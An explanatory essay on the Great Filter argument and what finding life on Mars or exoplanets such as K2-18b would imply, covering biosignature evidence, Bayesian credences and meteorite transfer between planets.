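# What Finding Extraterrestrial Life Would Tell Us About the Great Filter

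## The argument and where it came from

In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) argued that a completely sterile Mars would be good news for humanity. He thought traces of extinct bacteria or algae there would be bad news, and the fossil of a vertebrate-like creature would be the worst news ever printed on a newspaper's front page. He accepted that such a find would be scientifically valuable, but worried that it would imply a lower chance of humanity surviving long enough to spread beyond Earth.

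The reasoning rests on the Great Filter, an idea that the economist Robin Hanson had put forward twelve years earlier. The universe contains an enormous number of planets, yet astronomers see no sign that a civilisation from any of them has spread through space. Some step between dead matter and such a civilisation must therefore be extraordinarily improbable. If that step lies in the past, for instance at the origin of life, humanity has already been lucky enough to pass it. If it lies in the future, humanity is very unlikely to get through it. Finding life that began separately on a neighbouring planet would suggest that life begins easily, which would make one hopeful explanation, that the improbable step was the origin of life, much harder to believe.

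### The silence and the nine steps

The argument starts from the observation that nobody has seen an extraterrestrial civilisation, or any region of space that one has visibly altered. Bostrom relied on the absence of visitors and on nearly fifty years of radio searches without a signal. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, gave more weight to the absence of engineering. He argued that colonists from other stars would by now have rebuilt much of the asteroid belt and perhaps taken Jupiter apart, yet astronomers explain the solar system, the nearby stars and other galaxies very well by physical processes that don't involve life.

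Surveys have since quantified part of this. A civilisation that captures much of its galaxy's starlight has to shed the energy as heat, which would appear as an infrared glow. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) states that if a search of n galaxies finds nothing, the share that hosts such a civilisation is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) describes a null result for roughly three million galaxies, which by the same rule would mean that fewer than one in a million hosts one. But that result constrains only galaxies whose stars are completely enclosed and whose waste heat is emitted at very low temperatures. An earlier search of about 100,000 sources could exclude only civilisations that intercept more than 50 to 80 per cent of the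 starlight, since ordinary dusty galaxies also glow in the infrared. Both searches could have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light.

The argument also needs a reason to expect that civilisations, if they were common, would be conspicuous. Hanson argues from evolution that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and that only a few individuals need to try a new one, even if the rest stay at home. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, competitors in Europe carried on. Bostrom adds an estimate of how long it would take to spread through the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years across. Self-replicating probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years. At a hundredth, they might need twenty million, which is still short compared with the billions of years that intelligent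 life takes to evolve.

Every civilisation may prefer to stay home, or may hide. Neither author can rule this out, but both point out that it would have to hold without exception, because a single expansionist civilisation could fill the galaxy. Hanson considered a version in which nearly all visible matter is a nature reserve. Someone would have to police it everywhere and for ever, because the energy of just one star could power a signal detectable across the universe.

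Hanson laid out the path from dead matter to a visible civilisation as nine steps, and did not regard the list as complete:

1. the right star system, with organic material
2. something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple single-celled life, such as bacteria
4. complex single-celled life, including cells with a nucleus
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
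8. humanity's present stage
9. a "colonisation explosion", an expansion that fills the reachable universe

We see no sign of expanding civilisations, which implies that at least one of these steps is far less probable than it looks. The Great Filter could be at any of them. If there are routes to an expanding civilisation that bypass these steps, the puzzle gets harder, because those routes have produced nothing visible either.

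A compact way to write this, in the notation of Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, uses four quantities. N is the number of suitable planets, r the chance that one of them develops simple life, s the chance that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours, and q the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible across space. Their product is the expected number of visible civilisations, and the filter is the claim that

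N × r × s × q ≲ 1.

The bound is approximate because all planets could fail even when the expected number of successes, Nrsq, is above one. If planets succeed or fail independently, the chance that none succeeds is about e^(−Nrsq), which is 37 per cent when Nrsq is one, 5 per cent when it is three, and about one in 22,000 when it is ten. An empty sky is therefore unsurprising if Nrsq is near or below one, and very surprising if it is much larger.

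With N near 10²², the product of the three chances can be no more than about 10⁻²². If they were all equal, each would be about one in twenty million. The silence alone does not determine how the improbability is divided among them, which is why a discovery would be informative. Suppose biologists established that r and s were each one in a hundred. Then q could be no more than about 10⁻¹⁸, and a civilisation at humanity's stage would have essentially no prospect of spreading through space.

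Some explanations that sound sufficient are also too weak for a number this large. Bostrom uses round figures of 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. If a civilisation like ours arose only once per galaxy, that would account for a factor of 10¹¹ but leave another 10¹¹ unexplained, because expansion between galaxies also looks feasible on these timescales. Hanson made the same point, that a merely rare step is far from improbable enough.

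### Why our own existence is weak evidence

The argument that finding life on Mars would make our future look worse uses three terms from probability. A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability, so someone who thinks life is as likely as not to start easily on Earth-like planets has a credence of 50 per cent that it does. A prior is a person's credence before seeing a given piece of evidence, such as that 50 per cent before any sample from Mars has reached a laboratory. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. If independent life on Mars had a 10 per cent chance where life starts easily and a 0.1 per cent chance where it does not, finding it would have a likelihood ratio of 100 and would raise the credence from 50 to 99 per cent.

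Those figures are only illustrative, but they show a difficulty with the most natural objection to the argument. The objection is that life and intelligence arose on the one planet anyone has studied closely, which suggests that they arise easily.

Bostrom replies that this evidence suffers from an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can make observations only from places that produced observers. People will find that intelligent life arose on their own planet whether it arises on a large share of suitable planets or on one in a million billion, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their credence should not change. This holds only if the universe is big enough for the second case to produce anyone. Ours is, because a rate of one in a million billion across 10²² planets would still yield about ten million civilisations, and each of them would find that every step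 needed to produce it had succeeded.

Mars is different, because humans would be here to examine it whether or not anything had ever lived there. A Martian microbe could therefore provide information about r that the whole history of life on Earth does not. Philosophers still dispute whether our own existence really provides no evidence about r. The answer depends on whether one accepts the self-sampling assumption (one should reason as a random member of the observers who actually exist) or the self-indication assumption (one should favour hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist).

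### A meteorite in August 1996

Hanson's paper began as a reaction to a news story. In 1984 an American expedition collected a rock, ALH84001, in the Allan Hills of Antarctica, but for nine years nobody recognised that it might have come from Mars. On 6 August 1996 NASA announced that the rock might contain traces of microscopic life more than three billion years old. NASA called the evidence "exciting, even compelling, but not conclusive" in a statement reproduced in PBS's *Meteorite from Mars points to possibility of life on other planets*. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Martian Message*, a leak forced NASA to make the announcement before the scientific paper was due in the journal *Science* on 16 August.

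The case combined several clues, none of them decisive. NASA's press release of 7 August, *Meteorite Yields Evidence of Primitive Life on Early Mars*, lists carbon compounds of a kind that decaying microbes leave behind, iron sulphides and magnetite like those some bacteria produce, and tiny egg-shaped and tubular structures that resembled fossil bacteria. David McKay, who co-led the work, thought it most compelling that all of these lay within a few hundred-thousandths of an inch of one another. His colleague Everett Gibson hoped the question would be resolved within a year or two.

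Later studies went against the 1996 team's claim to have found signs of life in a Martian meteorite. The review *Inhabited or Uninhabited?* found the supposed fossils too small for bacterial cells and the magnetite inconclusive. In *Organic synthesis associated with serpentinization and carbonation on early Mars* (2022), a team under Andrew Steele of the Carnegie Institution for Science concluded that water reacting with rock had made the organic material without life. Two members of the 1996 team rejected that interpretation and stood by their observations, as the Associated Press reported in *Study nixes Mars life in meteorite found in Antarctica* (2022).

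Hanson (1996) posted *Mars life implications* to an internet mailing list in August 1996, two days after the claim of life on Mars. His first thought was about timing, not humanity's prospects. Life seemed to have gone from nothing to complex single cells within a few hundred million years of Earth and Mars cooling, which struck him as improbably fast. He thought it more likely that life had evolved more slowly elsewhere and then travelled here, an idea known as panspermia.

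The next day, 9 August, he decided he had not explained his reasoning. In a second message, *Re: Mars life implications* (1996), he announced a short paper he had written that morning, "The Great Filter". In its abstract, he already argued that because space looks dead, a great filter stands between dead matter and lasting, expanding life, and that the origin of life is important evidence about how far along this filter humanity has come. In that first version, the easier our evolution was, the bleaker our chances "must be". By 1998 he had softened this to "probably are". The later wording is safer because the conclusion depends on what a person already believed about every other step.

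The failure of the fossil claim did not undermine Hanson's argument, which was about what would follow if there was life on Mars and it had a separate origin. Twelve years later, with new Mars missions in preparation, Bostrom returned to the argument, credited Hanson for the term "Great Filter," and gave the argument the form most people now know.

### Bostrom's argument, premise by premise

Bostrom's essay is informal, but his reasoning can be divided into six premises, and someone could reject any one of them while accepting the others.

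1. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars and no visible civilisation, so one or more steps on the way to such a civilisation must be extremely improbable. The filter is behind us, ahead of us, or partly both. Would civilisations really be visible if they were common?
2. A probe finds life on Mars, living or extinct. Is it life? The record is poor: as Nadia Drake, in *Has NASA already found life on Mars?*, recounts, earlier claims of Martian life have evaporated each time scientists looked again with sharper tools.
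3. The Martian life arose independently of life on Earth. Is it independent? Hanson saw that if an impact had carried living cells from one planet to the other, the find would teach us little more than we knew before.
4. Two separate origins around one star would mean that life has begun millions of times across the galaxy. Is it common? Bostrom writes that it "surely" must be, which is a strong word to rest on two neighbouring planets.
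5. If r is not small, the improbability has to sit in s or q. What is left? Several candidate steps after the origin of life are still behind us, and the argument gives no automatic reason to skip over them to the future.
6. If nearly all civilisations at our stage fail to spread, humanity should expect to fail as well, having no reason to think itself luckier than the rest. What could stop almost every one of them? Bostrom's main suspect is some technology that nearly all civilisations discover and hardly any survive.

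If all six hold, a confirmed find should raise one's credence that the filter is ahead, by an amount that depends on what the probe finds. A fossil bacterium would make steps two and three on Hanson's list look easy, leaving four large biological transitions where the filter could still lie. A multicellular organism would make most of those look easy too. A vertebrate would leave little in the past except the rise of tool-using intelligence, so Bostrom ranks it as the worst case. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020) generalize this in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, arguing that life elsewhere is worse news the closer its stage of development is to our own. They also stress that there may be several very improbable steps, which limits the comfort in finding nothing. A lifeless Mars would be consistent with a filter at the origin of life, but equally consistent with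 a second filter still to come. Bostrom accepts this and claims only that a barren Mars would give "some grounds for hope".

### Where Hanson thought the filter was

Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in the biological evolution of life and intelligence, the steps he believed we understand least, and he did not conclude that humanity is probably doomed. He found explanations based on the behaviour of advanced societies weaker, because they have to apply to nearly every society. He considered it possible but unlikely that only one world in a million at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological ruin, and even that would leave most of the filter unexplained.

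He supported this with a result about steps that proceed by trial and error. If all the steps are completed within a limited time, the hard ones will on average have taken roughly equally long, however hard they were. For example, suppose a burglar has one hour to pick five locks in order, with one, two, three, four and five dials of ten digits. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the burglar nearly always fails. In the rare cases of success, the first two locks take about their usual time, the third takes 0.20 hours on average, and the last two take 0.24 hours each, even though the fifth is ten times harder than the fourth. About the same amount of time is left over at the end.

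Observers on Earth are looking back at a history in which every step so far succeeded. The fossil record shows about five major innovations at roughly equal intervals, and after adjusting for complications Hanson estimated seven to nine hard steps. The fit is loose, and several of the innovations coincide with environmental changes, such as the rise of oxygen or the end of a severe ice age. Hanson allowed that these changes may have determined when the innovations occurred.

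The lock example also bears on how Bostrom picks his candidates. He looks for transitions that happened only once and took a very long time after their preconditions were in place. Cells with a nucleus meet both criteria because, as far as anyone knows, they appeared only once, and they did so after some 1.8 billion years of simpler cells. Sight and flight don't qualify because they evolved several times. On Hanson's model, a long delay helps distinguish hard steps from easy ones, but not hard steps from astronomically hard ones. The Great Filter requires either an astronomically hard step or a good number of hard ones.

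Hanson showed how many hurdles might together make up the filter. In his example, life needs the right kind of star and planet, must then pass nine hard biological steps, and must finally avoid self-destruction. If each of these eleven hurdles has a one per cent chance of success, the chance of clearing them all is 10⁻²², the figure needed to explain the silence. Ten of the eleven are behind us in this example, so nearly all of the filter is in the past, as Hanson believed, but humanity still has only a one per cent chance of avoiding self-destruction.

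## From a reported sign to confirmed life

Bostrom's argument begins with a probe that finds life on Mars. So far, on Mars and elsewhere, scientists have reported only biosignatures, which are observable signs that living things could have produced, such as a gas or a pattern of minerals. Most of these signs could also have a non-living cause. Until scientists rule out such causes, even a precisely measured sign is weak evidence for life.

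### How much a sign should count

Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds, where odds of 1 to 99 are the same as a credence of 1 per cent:

posterior odds of life = prior odds of life × P(sign | life) / P(sign | no life)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, where P(sign | life) is the chance of seeing the sign if there is or was life at the site.

Suppose a geologist has a credence of 1 per cent that a certain Martian lake once held microbes, and a rover then finds an odd mineral pattern in the lake bed. Microbes would have left such a pattern 30 per cent of the time, while the non-living reactions the geologist knows about would produce it 0.3 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100, which raises the odds that the lake held microbes from 1:99 to roughly even, or a credence of about 50 per cent.

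This assumes that the geologist has thought of every non-living reaction. Suppose there is also a 3 per cent chance that some process nobody has thought of would produce the pattern. P(sign | no life) is then 3.3 per cent, the likelihood ratio drops to 9, and the credence is 8 per cent instead of 50. More laboratory work on the known reactions would hardly help, because excluding all of them would only raise the credence to 9 per cent. If microbes would also have left the pattern every time, the credence would still be only 25 per cent.

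The 3 per cent is a guess, because nobody can measure how often a process no one has thought of occurs. Past claims give some reason not to set the figure near zero. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues, 2025) cites the Viking landers' search for microbes in Martian soil, the meteorite ALH84001 and phosphine on Venus. Other scientists challenged each claim, and nobody went on to confirm life.

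Jane Greaves and colleagues reported phosphine, a gas associated with life on Earth, in the atmosphere of Venus. Other researchers disputed the report, and it has not led to a confirmed detection of life.

### The detection scale and its weak rung

In 2021 James Green of NASA and colleagues called for a common scale for announcing such finds, now known as the Confidence of Life Detection scale. It has seven levels. The lowest is a possible signal, the middle ones require scientists to exclude contamination and known non-living sources, and the highest require independent evidence and follow-up observations. A later community report, which Stevenson and colleagues use as their standard, replaces the ladder with five questions that researchers should keep returning to:

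1. Is the signal real, or did the instrument or the analysis create it?
2. Have researchers identified it correctly?
3. Could something other than life produce it there?
4. Would life be likely to produce it in that environment?
5. Do independent lines of evidence point the same way?

The philosopher Peter Vickers and colleagues have criticised the demand that scientists rule out non-living causes. Scientists can test the causes on their list, but they cannot list every cause, and they should expect unfamiliar chemistry on a new kind of planet. In the example above, unlisted causes account for the 3 per cent that work on known reactions cannot remove.

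Confirmation is still possible despite this criticism. A second sign helps a good deal if explaining it without life would require a separate unknown process. In the lake-bed example, a second, fully independent sign with the same probabilities would raise the credence from 8 to about 45 per cent. But if one unknown process would produce both signs together, the second adds almost nothing. It is hard to judge whether two signs are independent when nobody knows what the alternative process would be.

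### Cheyava Falls

The best current candidate on Mars is Cheyava Falls, a mudstone that NASA's Perseverance rover examined in Jezero crater. The crater is 45 kilometres wide and held a lake fed by two river valleys billions of years ago (Tognetti, 2026, *Ancient Martian River Channel Yields Complex Organics*). Perseverance searched the rock for organic compounds with SHERLOC, an ultraviolet laser instrument on its arm, and drilled a core from it. In September 2025 NASA announced that the core held a potential biosignature, and Joel Hurowitz and colleagues published the scientific case in *Nature*.

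The rock has small "leopard spots", mineral patterns that occur together with organic carbon. Space Daily's *In an ancient Martian river channel, Perseverance drilled into a mudstone* (2026) notes that microbes on Earth can leave patterns like these when they consume organic matter, but that scientists have not ruled out non-living chemistry. Microbes that live without oxygen can get energy by moving electrons from organic matter to compounds of iron or sulphur, which changes the minerals around them. These reactions release energy whether or not a cell is there to use it. Microbes speed them up, but under some conditions they also happen without microbes. Evidence that the mud contained a usable source of energy therefore doesn't show that anything lived off that energy.

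More data on the case became available in June 2026. Measurements of two mudstones produced hundreds of detections of organic material. In *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*, Gohd (2026) quotes a statement describing this as "the most robust organic detection in Jezero crater". Thompson (2026) reports in *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules* that the material includes macromolecular carbon, which consists of large carbon-based molecules.

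Hundreds of detections leave little doubt that the rock contains organic carbon. They are much weaker evidence of its source, because carbon from a non-living source would also appear in hundreds of measurements. Meteorites carry large carbon molecules, and reactions between water and rock can make organic compounds, which is how Steele's team explained those in ALH84001. The finding still supports the biological interpretation somewhat, since microbes that fed on organic carbon would be unlikely to have lived in a rock without it.

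The spots and the carbon are real. The open question, which no measure of statistical significance captures, is whether ordinary chemistry could have made them under the conditions in that river channel. Inyama (2026) says in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* that only samples brought to Earth can settle it. Laboratories could measure isotope ratios in the carbon and the minerals, since living things tend to take up lighter isotopes, and could examine the spots at a far finer scale than a rover can.

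The core is still on Mars. NASA had Perseverance store its cores so that a later mission could collect them, and China plans to bring back other Martian samples with its Tianwen-3 mission. If Tianwen-3 found convincing fossils elsewhere on Mars, a biological origin for the Cheyava Falls spots would be considerably more probable, but the fossils would not show what made those spots. Having a sample on Earth does not guarantee agreement either, since scientists were still arguing about ALH84001 twenty-six years after the first claim.

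### K2-18b: one transit, many molecules

Scientists agree on what they are seeing in the Cheyava Falls rock but disagree about what made it. They don't yet agree that the data from the planet K2-18b contain a signal at all.

K2-18b orbits a small red star every 33 days, in the zone where liquid water might exist. It has about 8.6 times Earth's mass and 2.6 times its radius, a size no planet in the solar system has. Nikku Madhusudhan of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues think it may be a "hycean" world, with a global ocean under a hydrogen-rich atmosphere. Others think it could be a small relative of Neptune, with no habitable surface.

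Astronomers study the atmosphere of the planet K2-18 b when it passes in front of its star. Some starlight filters through the atmosphere, where each kind of molecule absorbs particular wavelengths, so the planet blocks slightly more light at those wavelengths. Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues observed a single passage on 25 and 26 April 2024 with MIRI, the mid-infrared instrument of the James Webb Space Telescope, and reported the results in *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025). The planet blocked about 0.28 per cent of the star's light. They interpreted variations of 300 to 400 parts per million in that dimming across wavelengths.

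The team tried to explain those variations with 20 molecules and found notable evidence for only two, dimethyl sulphide (DMS) and dimethyl disulphide (DMDS). On Earth, both come from living things, mainly in the sea. The two are hard to tell apart in these data, but the team reported at least one of them at 2.9 to 3.2 sigma. An earlier hint of DMS, from the telescope's near-infrared instruments, had ranged from below 1 to 2.4 sigma, depending on how the team aligned data from different detectors.

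The team calculated its "three sigma" by comparing a model of the atmosphere that included the sulphur gases with one that left them out. The likelihood ratios in favour of the first model lay between about 17 and 45, and the team converted these into sigmas. The result therefore doesn't mean there is a 99.7 per cent probability that the gas is there. With a ratio of 20, someone who initially thought DMS had a 1 per cent chance of being present should raise that to about 17 per cent, provided the two models cover all the serious possibilities.

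An earlier claim about the same planet had already run into this problem. *The Challenges of Detecting Gases in Exoplanet Atmospheres* (Welbanks, Nixon and colleagues, 2025) recounts that four independent analyses of Hubble Space Telescope data had reported water vapour there at 3.3 to 3.9 sigma. When the Webb telescope observed a wider range of wavelengths, the absorption turned out to be mostly methane, which one of the four analyses had not included in its models. A list of candidates can therefore leave out a common, well-known gas as well as explanations nobody has thought of yet.

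Welbanks and colleagues then applied the lesson to DMS. When they included 21 gases in the model at once and removed them one at a time, the evidence for each gas was below 2 sigma. Propyne, a simple hydrocarbon found in the atmospheres of Jupiter and Saturn, fitted the spectrum well without any sulphur gas. The team could not have tested every combination, because databases list hundreds of gases, and even ten can be combined into 1,024 model atmospheres, with 523,776 possible pairwise comparisons.

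Stevenson and colleagues raised a more basic doubt, about the detector. Measurements from neighbouring rows of pixels differed on average by 663 parts per million, more than twice the size of a typical feature in the published spectrum. Astronomers reduce this scatter by averaging several rows together. Stevenson's team recovered essentially the same spectrum when they grouped the rows as Madhusudhan's team had. But with groups of eight rows, which gave steadier results, 87.5 per cent of their fits did not favour DMS or DMDS.

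Madhusudhan's team had tested wider groupings too and found that their result survived. Stevenson and colleagues reply that this was to be expected, because the team had doubled and quadrupled the width of the groups without shifting where they began. I find the reply persuasive as far as it goes: a test that leaves the starting row fixed can't reveal an error that depends on the starting row.<br>

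Other re-analyses also counted against the claim. Luque and colleagues (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b*, combined the near-infrared and mid-infrared data and found too little evidence for either gas. Stevenson and colleagues summarise a study by Renyu Hu and colleagues that added near-infrared observations of four more passages of the planet across its star. That study firmly detected methane and carbon dioxide and inferred a water-rich interior, but found only marginal evidence for DMS. However, *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026), which used new laboratory measurements of how DMS and DMDS absorb infrared light, found no strong evidence for a water-rich interior and no need for DMS to explain the data.

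### The newest analysis

Madhusudhan's group has answered the criticism in two ways, first by widening the search. In *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules*, Pica-Ciamarra, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025) tested 661 molecules and found that only DMS was consistently favoured across the separate datasets, although the near-infrared result again depended on how they aligned the detectors.

The second was to look at other planets. In *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a fault in the instrument should leave similar marks on every planet's spectrum, while random noise should leave no resemblance between any of them. They found that K2-18b's spectrum resembled those of two other temperate planets of similar size, TOI-270 d and TOI-732 c, and that none of the three resembled the spectra of the seven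 hotter or larger planets in the sample. They concluded that the features probably come from molecules.

This is a sensible test, but the result is modest. By chance alone, K2-18b's spectrum would resemble that of TOI-270 d or TOI-732 c as closely as it does about 2 or 3 per cent of the time in each case, and those two planets' spectra would resemble each other as closely as they do about 10 per cent of the time. Their spectra also came only from the two processing pipelines that Madhusudhan's team had used for K2-18b, so shared processing might explain part of the resemblance.

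If the resemblance is real, it doesn't particularly support DMS as the explanation. Adding DMS hardly improves the fit for TOI-270 d. The best-fitting molecule is chloroethane for K2-18b, cyclohexane for TOI-732 c and benzonitrile for TOI-270 d. A shared feature might come from chemistry common to this class of planet, and there is no obvious reason why that chemistry should involve life.

In Binet and colleagues' analysis, the results also depend heavily on how the data are processed. A planet with a featureless spectrum would produce deviations as large as those in the two original versions of the K2-18b spectrum 38 and 26 per cent of the time, so on this test those versions may contain no signal. For three versions that Luque's team made from the same observation, the chance is about one in a thousand or less. The likelihood ratio for another hydrocarbon, 2-butene, is about 3 in one version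 and about 16,000 in another. Processing therefore adds more uncertainty than the quoted sigmas reflect.

Madhusudhan and colleagues argue that if K2-18b does have DMS, life is the most likely source, because they infer at least 10 parts per million, compared with less than about one part per billion in Earth's air. Experiments have made DMS without life by exposing mixtures of methane and hydrogen sulphide to ultraviolet light, but DMS breaks down within minutes, and nobody has detected hydrogen sulphide on K2-18b. Comets contain some DMS, but they are too small to supply a planet's atmosphere, and the heat of impact would destroy most of their DMS.

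These are good arguments against the known alternatives. But the high abundance is also a problem for the biological explanation, because organisms would need to release sulphur gases at about twenty times the rate they do on Earth. Stevenson and colleagues add that so much DMS should come with plenty of ethane, which forms when light breaks DMS apart, and Madhusudhan's team did not report any ethane.

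More observing time could resolve much of this. Madhusudhan and colleagues estimated that one to three more passages, or 8 to 24 hours of telescope time, could raise the significance to 4 or 5 sigma if the signal is real. According to Binet and colleagues, no new mid-infrared observation of K2-18b was planned as of September 2026. The telescope is scheduled to observe TOI-270 d again in the mid-infrared, and to observe three more temperate planets of similar size. Those observations could show whether the shared feature is real, but only repeating the K2-18b observation can directly check the original claim.

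### Rough credences

The published significance figures for K2-18b concern molecules, not life, so a credence in life requires further assumptions. Specialists are divided on whether the signal is real, and this estimate uses an even chance. Binet and colleagues list ten molecules that fit both original versions of the spectrum. If exactly one of them causes the signal and all were equally plausible beforehand, their likelihood ratios give DMS a probability of about 8 per cent. If there is also an even chance that life is the source of any DMS, the credence in life is 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.5, or about 2 per cent.

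The assumption of equal plausibility is the easiest to challenge. Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues note that the rival gases have few known sources. Someone who gave DMS a 40 per cent share for that reason would arrive at 10 per cent. That seems high for a planet that may not have a habitable surface, and a few per cent is reasonable.

The measurements for Cheyava Falls are firmer, but the probability that they indicate life depends heavily on the prior. Nobody has excluded the non-living explanations, so a likelihood ratio between 3 and 10 seems fair, though this range is a judgement.

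| Prior credence that microbes lived there | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 3 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 25 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 91 per cent |

People can reason correctly from the same rock and still disagree about the spots, because they start with different priors. Someone who thinks that life rarely begins, even in a suitable lake, will start near the top row and still think the spots are probably chemistry, while someone who thinks it begins easily will start near the bottom and think they are probably fossils. With a prior of 5 to 10 per cent and a ratio near the low end, the credence in life is between about one in seven and one in four. Life here means life of any kind, including microbes that reached Mars from Earth inside a meteorite.

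## A second origin or a relative of Earth life

Bostrom's argument works only if Martian life began separately from life on Earth. If life instead traveled from one planet to the other on rock thrown out by an impact, biologists would still know of only one origin of life.

Even a modest chance of transfer makes finding life on Mars much weaker evidence that life starts easily. In the earlier illustration, independent life on Mars had a 10 per cent chance where life starts easily and a 0.1 per cent chance where it does not. If rocks from Earth had a 5 per cent chance of bringing life to Mars when none had begun there, the chance of finding life would be 14.5 per cent in the easy case and 5.1 per cent in the hard one. Life found in the hard case would be more likely to be related to Earth life than life found in the easy case. The likelihood ratio would drop from 100 to 2.8, and a 50 per cent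 credence that life starts easily would rise to 74 per cent instead of 99.

### How rock travels between Mars and Earth

According to *Interplanetary transmissions of life in an evolutionary context* (2020), 142 of the more than 62,000 meteorites found on Earth came from Mars. It is uncertain whether anything living could survive the trip inside one.

An impact can launch some rock from Mars without heating it enough to sterilise it. Escaping Mars takes a speed of about 5 kilometres per second, and the kinetic energy at that speed looks sufficient to sterilise a rock if spread evenly through it as heat. But *Natural Lithopanspermia to Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) explains that the shock from an impact reflects off the ground, and the reflected wave throws out rock near the surface without exposing it to the extreme pressures deeper down. The interior of the Martian meteorite ALH84001 apparently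 never got hotter than about 40 °C after it left Mars.

Some microbes can also withstand high pressure. In the PNAS Nexus paper *Microbe survives the pressures of impact-induced ejection from Mars*, Lily Zhao, K. T. Ramesh and colleagues put *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium unusually resistant to radiation, between two steel plates and struck them with a third. Many cells survived 1.4 gigapascals, about 14,000 times atmospheric pressure, and some survived nearly 3 gigapascals.

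The flight from Mars to Earth is a bigger problem. Turyshev cites measurements showing that the known Martian meteorites spent between 350,000 and 16 million years in space. But about 1 per cent of the rock thrown off Mars can reach Earth within 16,000 years, and about 0.01 per cent within a century. On a trip of 100 to 10,000 years, 1 to 10 centimetres of rock might protect cells from radiation. On a trip of 100,000 to ten million years, they would need half a metre to a metre. A thin layer of rock can expose cells at the centre to more radiation than no rock at all, because cosmic rays produce showers of secondary particles inside it.

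Entry into Earth's atmosphere heats the outside of the rock for roughly 100 to 1,000 seconds. Heat penetrates to a depth of about 2√(αt) in time t, where α measures how quickly heat spreads through the material. For rock, α is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, so the heat reaches a depth of about 2 to 6 centimetres. Researchers know less about the final impact, which would be much gentler in deep water or soft sediment than on hard rock.

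If radiation and heat sterilise an outer layer of thickness d in a rock of radius R, the share of its volume that stays protected is

(1 − d/R)³.

On a long flight, between 4 and 30 per cent of the volume of a rock three metres across would stay protected, but none of a rock 60 centimetres across would. Turyshev also calculated that, in a population of fragments with radii up to one metre, a sterilised layer 5 centimetres thick leaves 48 per cent of the combined volume protected, while a layer 50 centimetres thick leaves only 1.4 per cent. The chance of transfer therefore depends heavily on how large the lightly shocked fragments can be, which Turyshev has to treat as an unknown.

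Fast journeys avoid most of this difficulty. Davis, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Could life have been transferred from Mars to Earth?*, simulated 100,000 particles leaving Mars in each of four scenarios. When the particles left backwards along Mars's orbit, the first reached Earth within a decade. To get enough hits, the team gave Earth a radius of a million kilometres, then scaled the result down to Earth's true size, which gave about 3.5 hits per 100,000 particles. That figure is probably too low, because the enlarged Earth removed nearly nine in ten particles, most of which would have missed the real Earth on that approach and had many more chances to hit it later.

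In *Seeding Life on the Moons of the Outer Planets via Lithopanspermia*, Worth, Sigurdsson and House (2013) simulated the paths of tens of thousands of rocks over ten million years, keeping Earth at its real size. They found that 2.6 per cent of the rocks from Mars hit Earth, while 0.18 per cent of those from Earth hit Mars. They estimated that over the past 3.5 billion years, about 21 million rocks that could have carried life, with a total mass of seven billion tonnes, went from Mars to Earth, and about 360,000, totalling 120 million tonnes, went the other way. These estimates count only rocks at least three metres across that stayed below 100 °C and one gigapascal of pressure at launch. If life on the two planets is related, the difference in transport alone makes Mars the more likely place of origin.

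Many of those 21 million would still have arrived sterile. The typical flight in the simulation took 5.2 million years. Worth and colleagues adopt estimates that a three-metre rock would protect *D. radiodurans* for ten million years but spores of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* for only 3.3 million.

*How bio-friendly is the universe* calls it "almost inevitable" that Mars and Earth have contaminated each other repeatedly. They have clearly exchanged rock, but transferring life also requires that one planet had life, that it lived inside the rock instead of on its surface, and that the survivors landed somewhere they could grow. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely these conditions are. But with hundreds of thousands of opportunities even in the less favourable direction, there is no good reason to presume that life on Mars would have originated independently.

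### The outer moons and other stars

Europa, a moon of Jupiter, and Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, both have oceans under their ice. Worth and colleagues estimated how many rocks of the same kind would have reached them in 3.5 billion years:

| Destination | Rocks from Earth | Rocks from Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 360,000 | – |
| Europa | about 6 | about 5 |
| Enceladus | 1 to 3 | fewer than 2 |

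The figures for Enceladus are especially rough. Worth and colleagues list three rocks from Earth reaching Enceladus. But they also estimate that 14,000 hit Saturn and that Enceladus receives one for every 14,000 that hit the planet, which implies only one rock. The Saturn estimate is based on just three simulated hits.

A rock bound for either moon typically spends about eight or nine million years in space. It then hits the surface with no thick atmosphere to slow it down, and any surviving organisms have to get through the ice. That may have been easier early on, when the moons were warmer, and the heavy bombardment before 3.8 billion years ago could have delivered at least as many rocks again. Worth and colleagues conclude that scientists can't assume life there would be independent. That is sensible advice for planning a mission, which should carry the means to check. But a successful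 transfer is much less likely with a few rocks that have poor prospects than with hundreds of thousands. If its chance were one in 10,000, the likelihood ratio in the example above would be 91 instead of 2.8.

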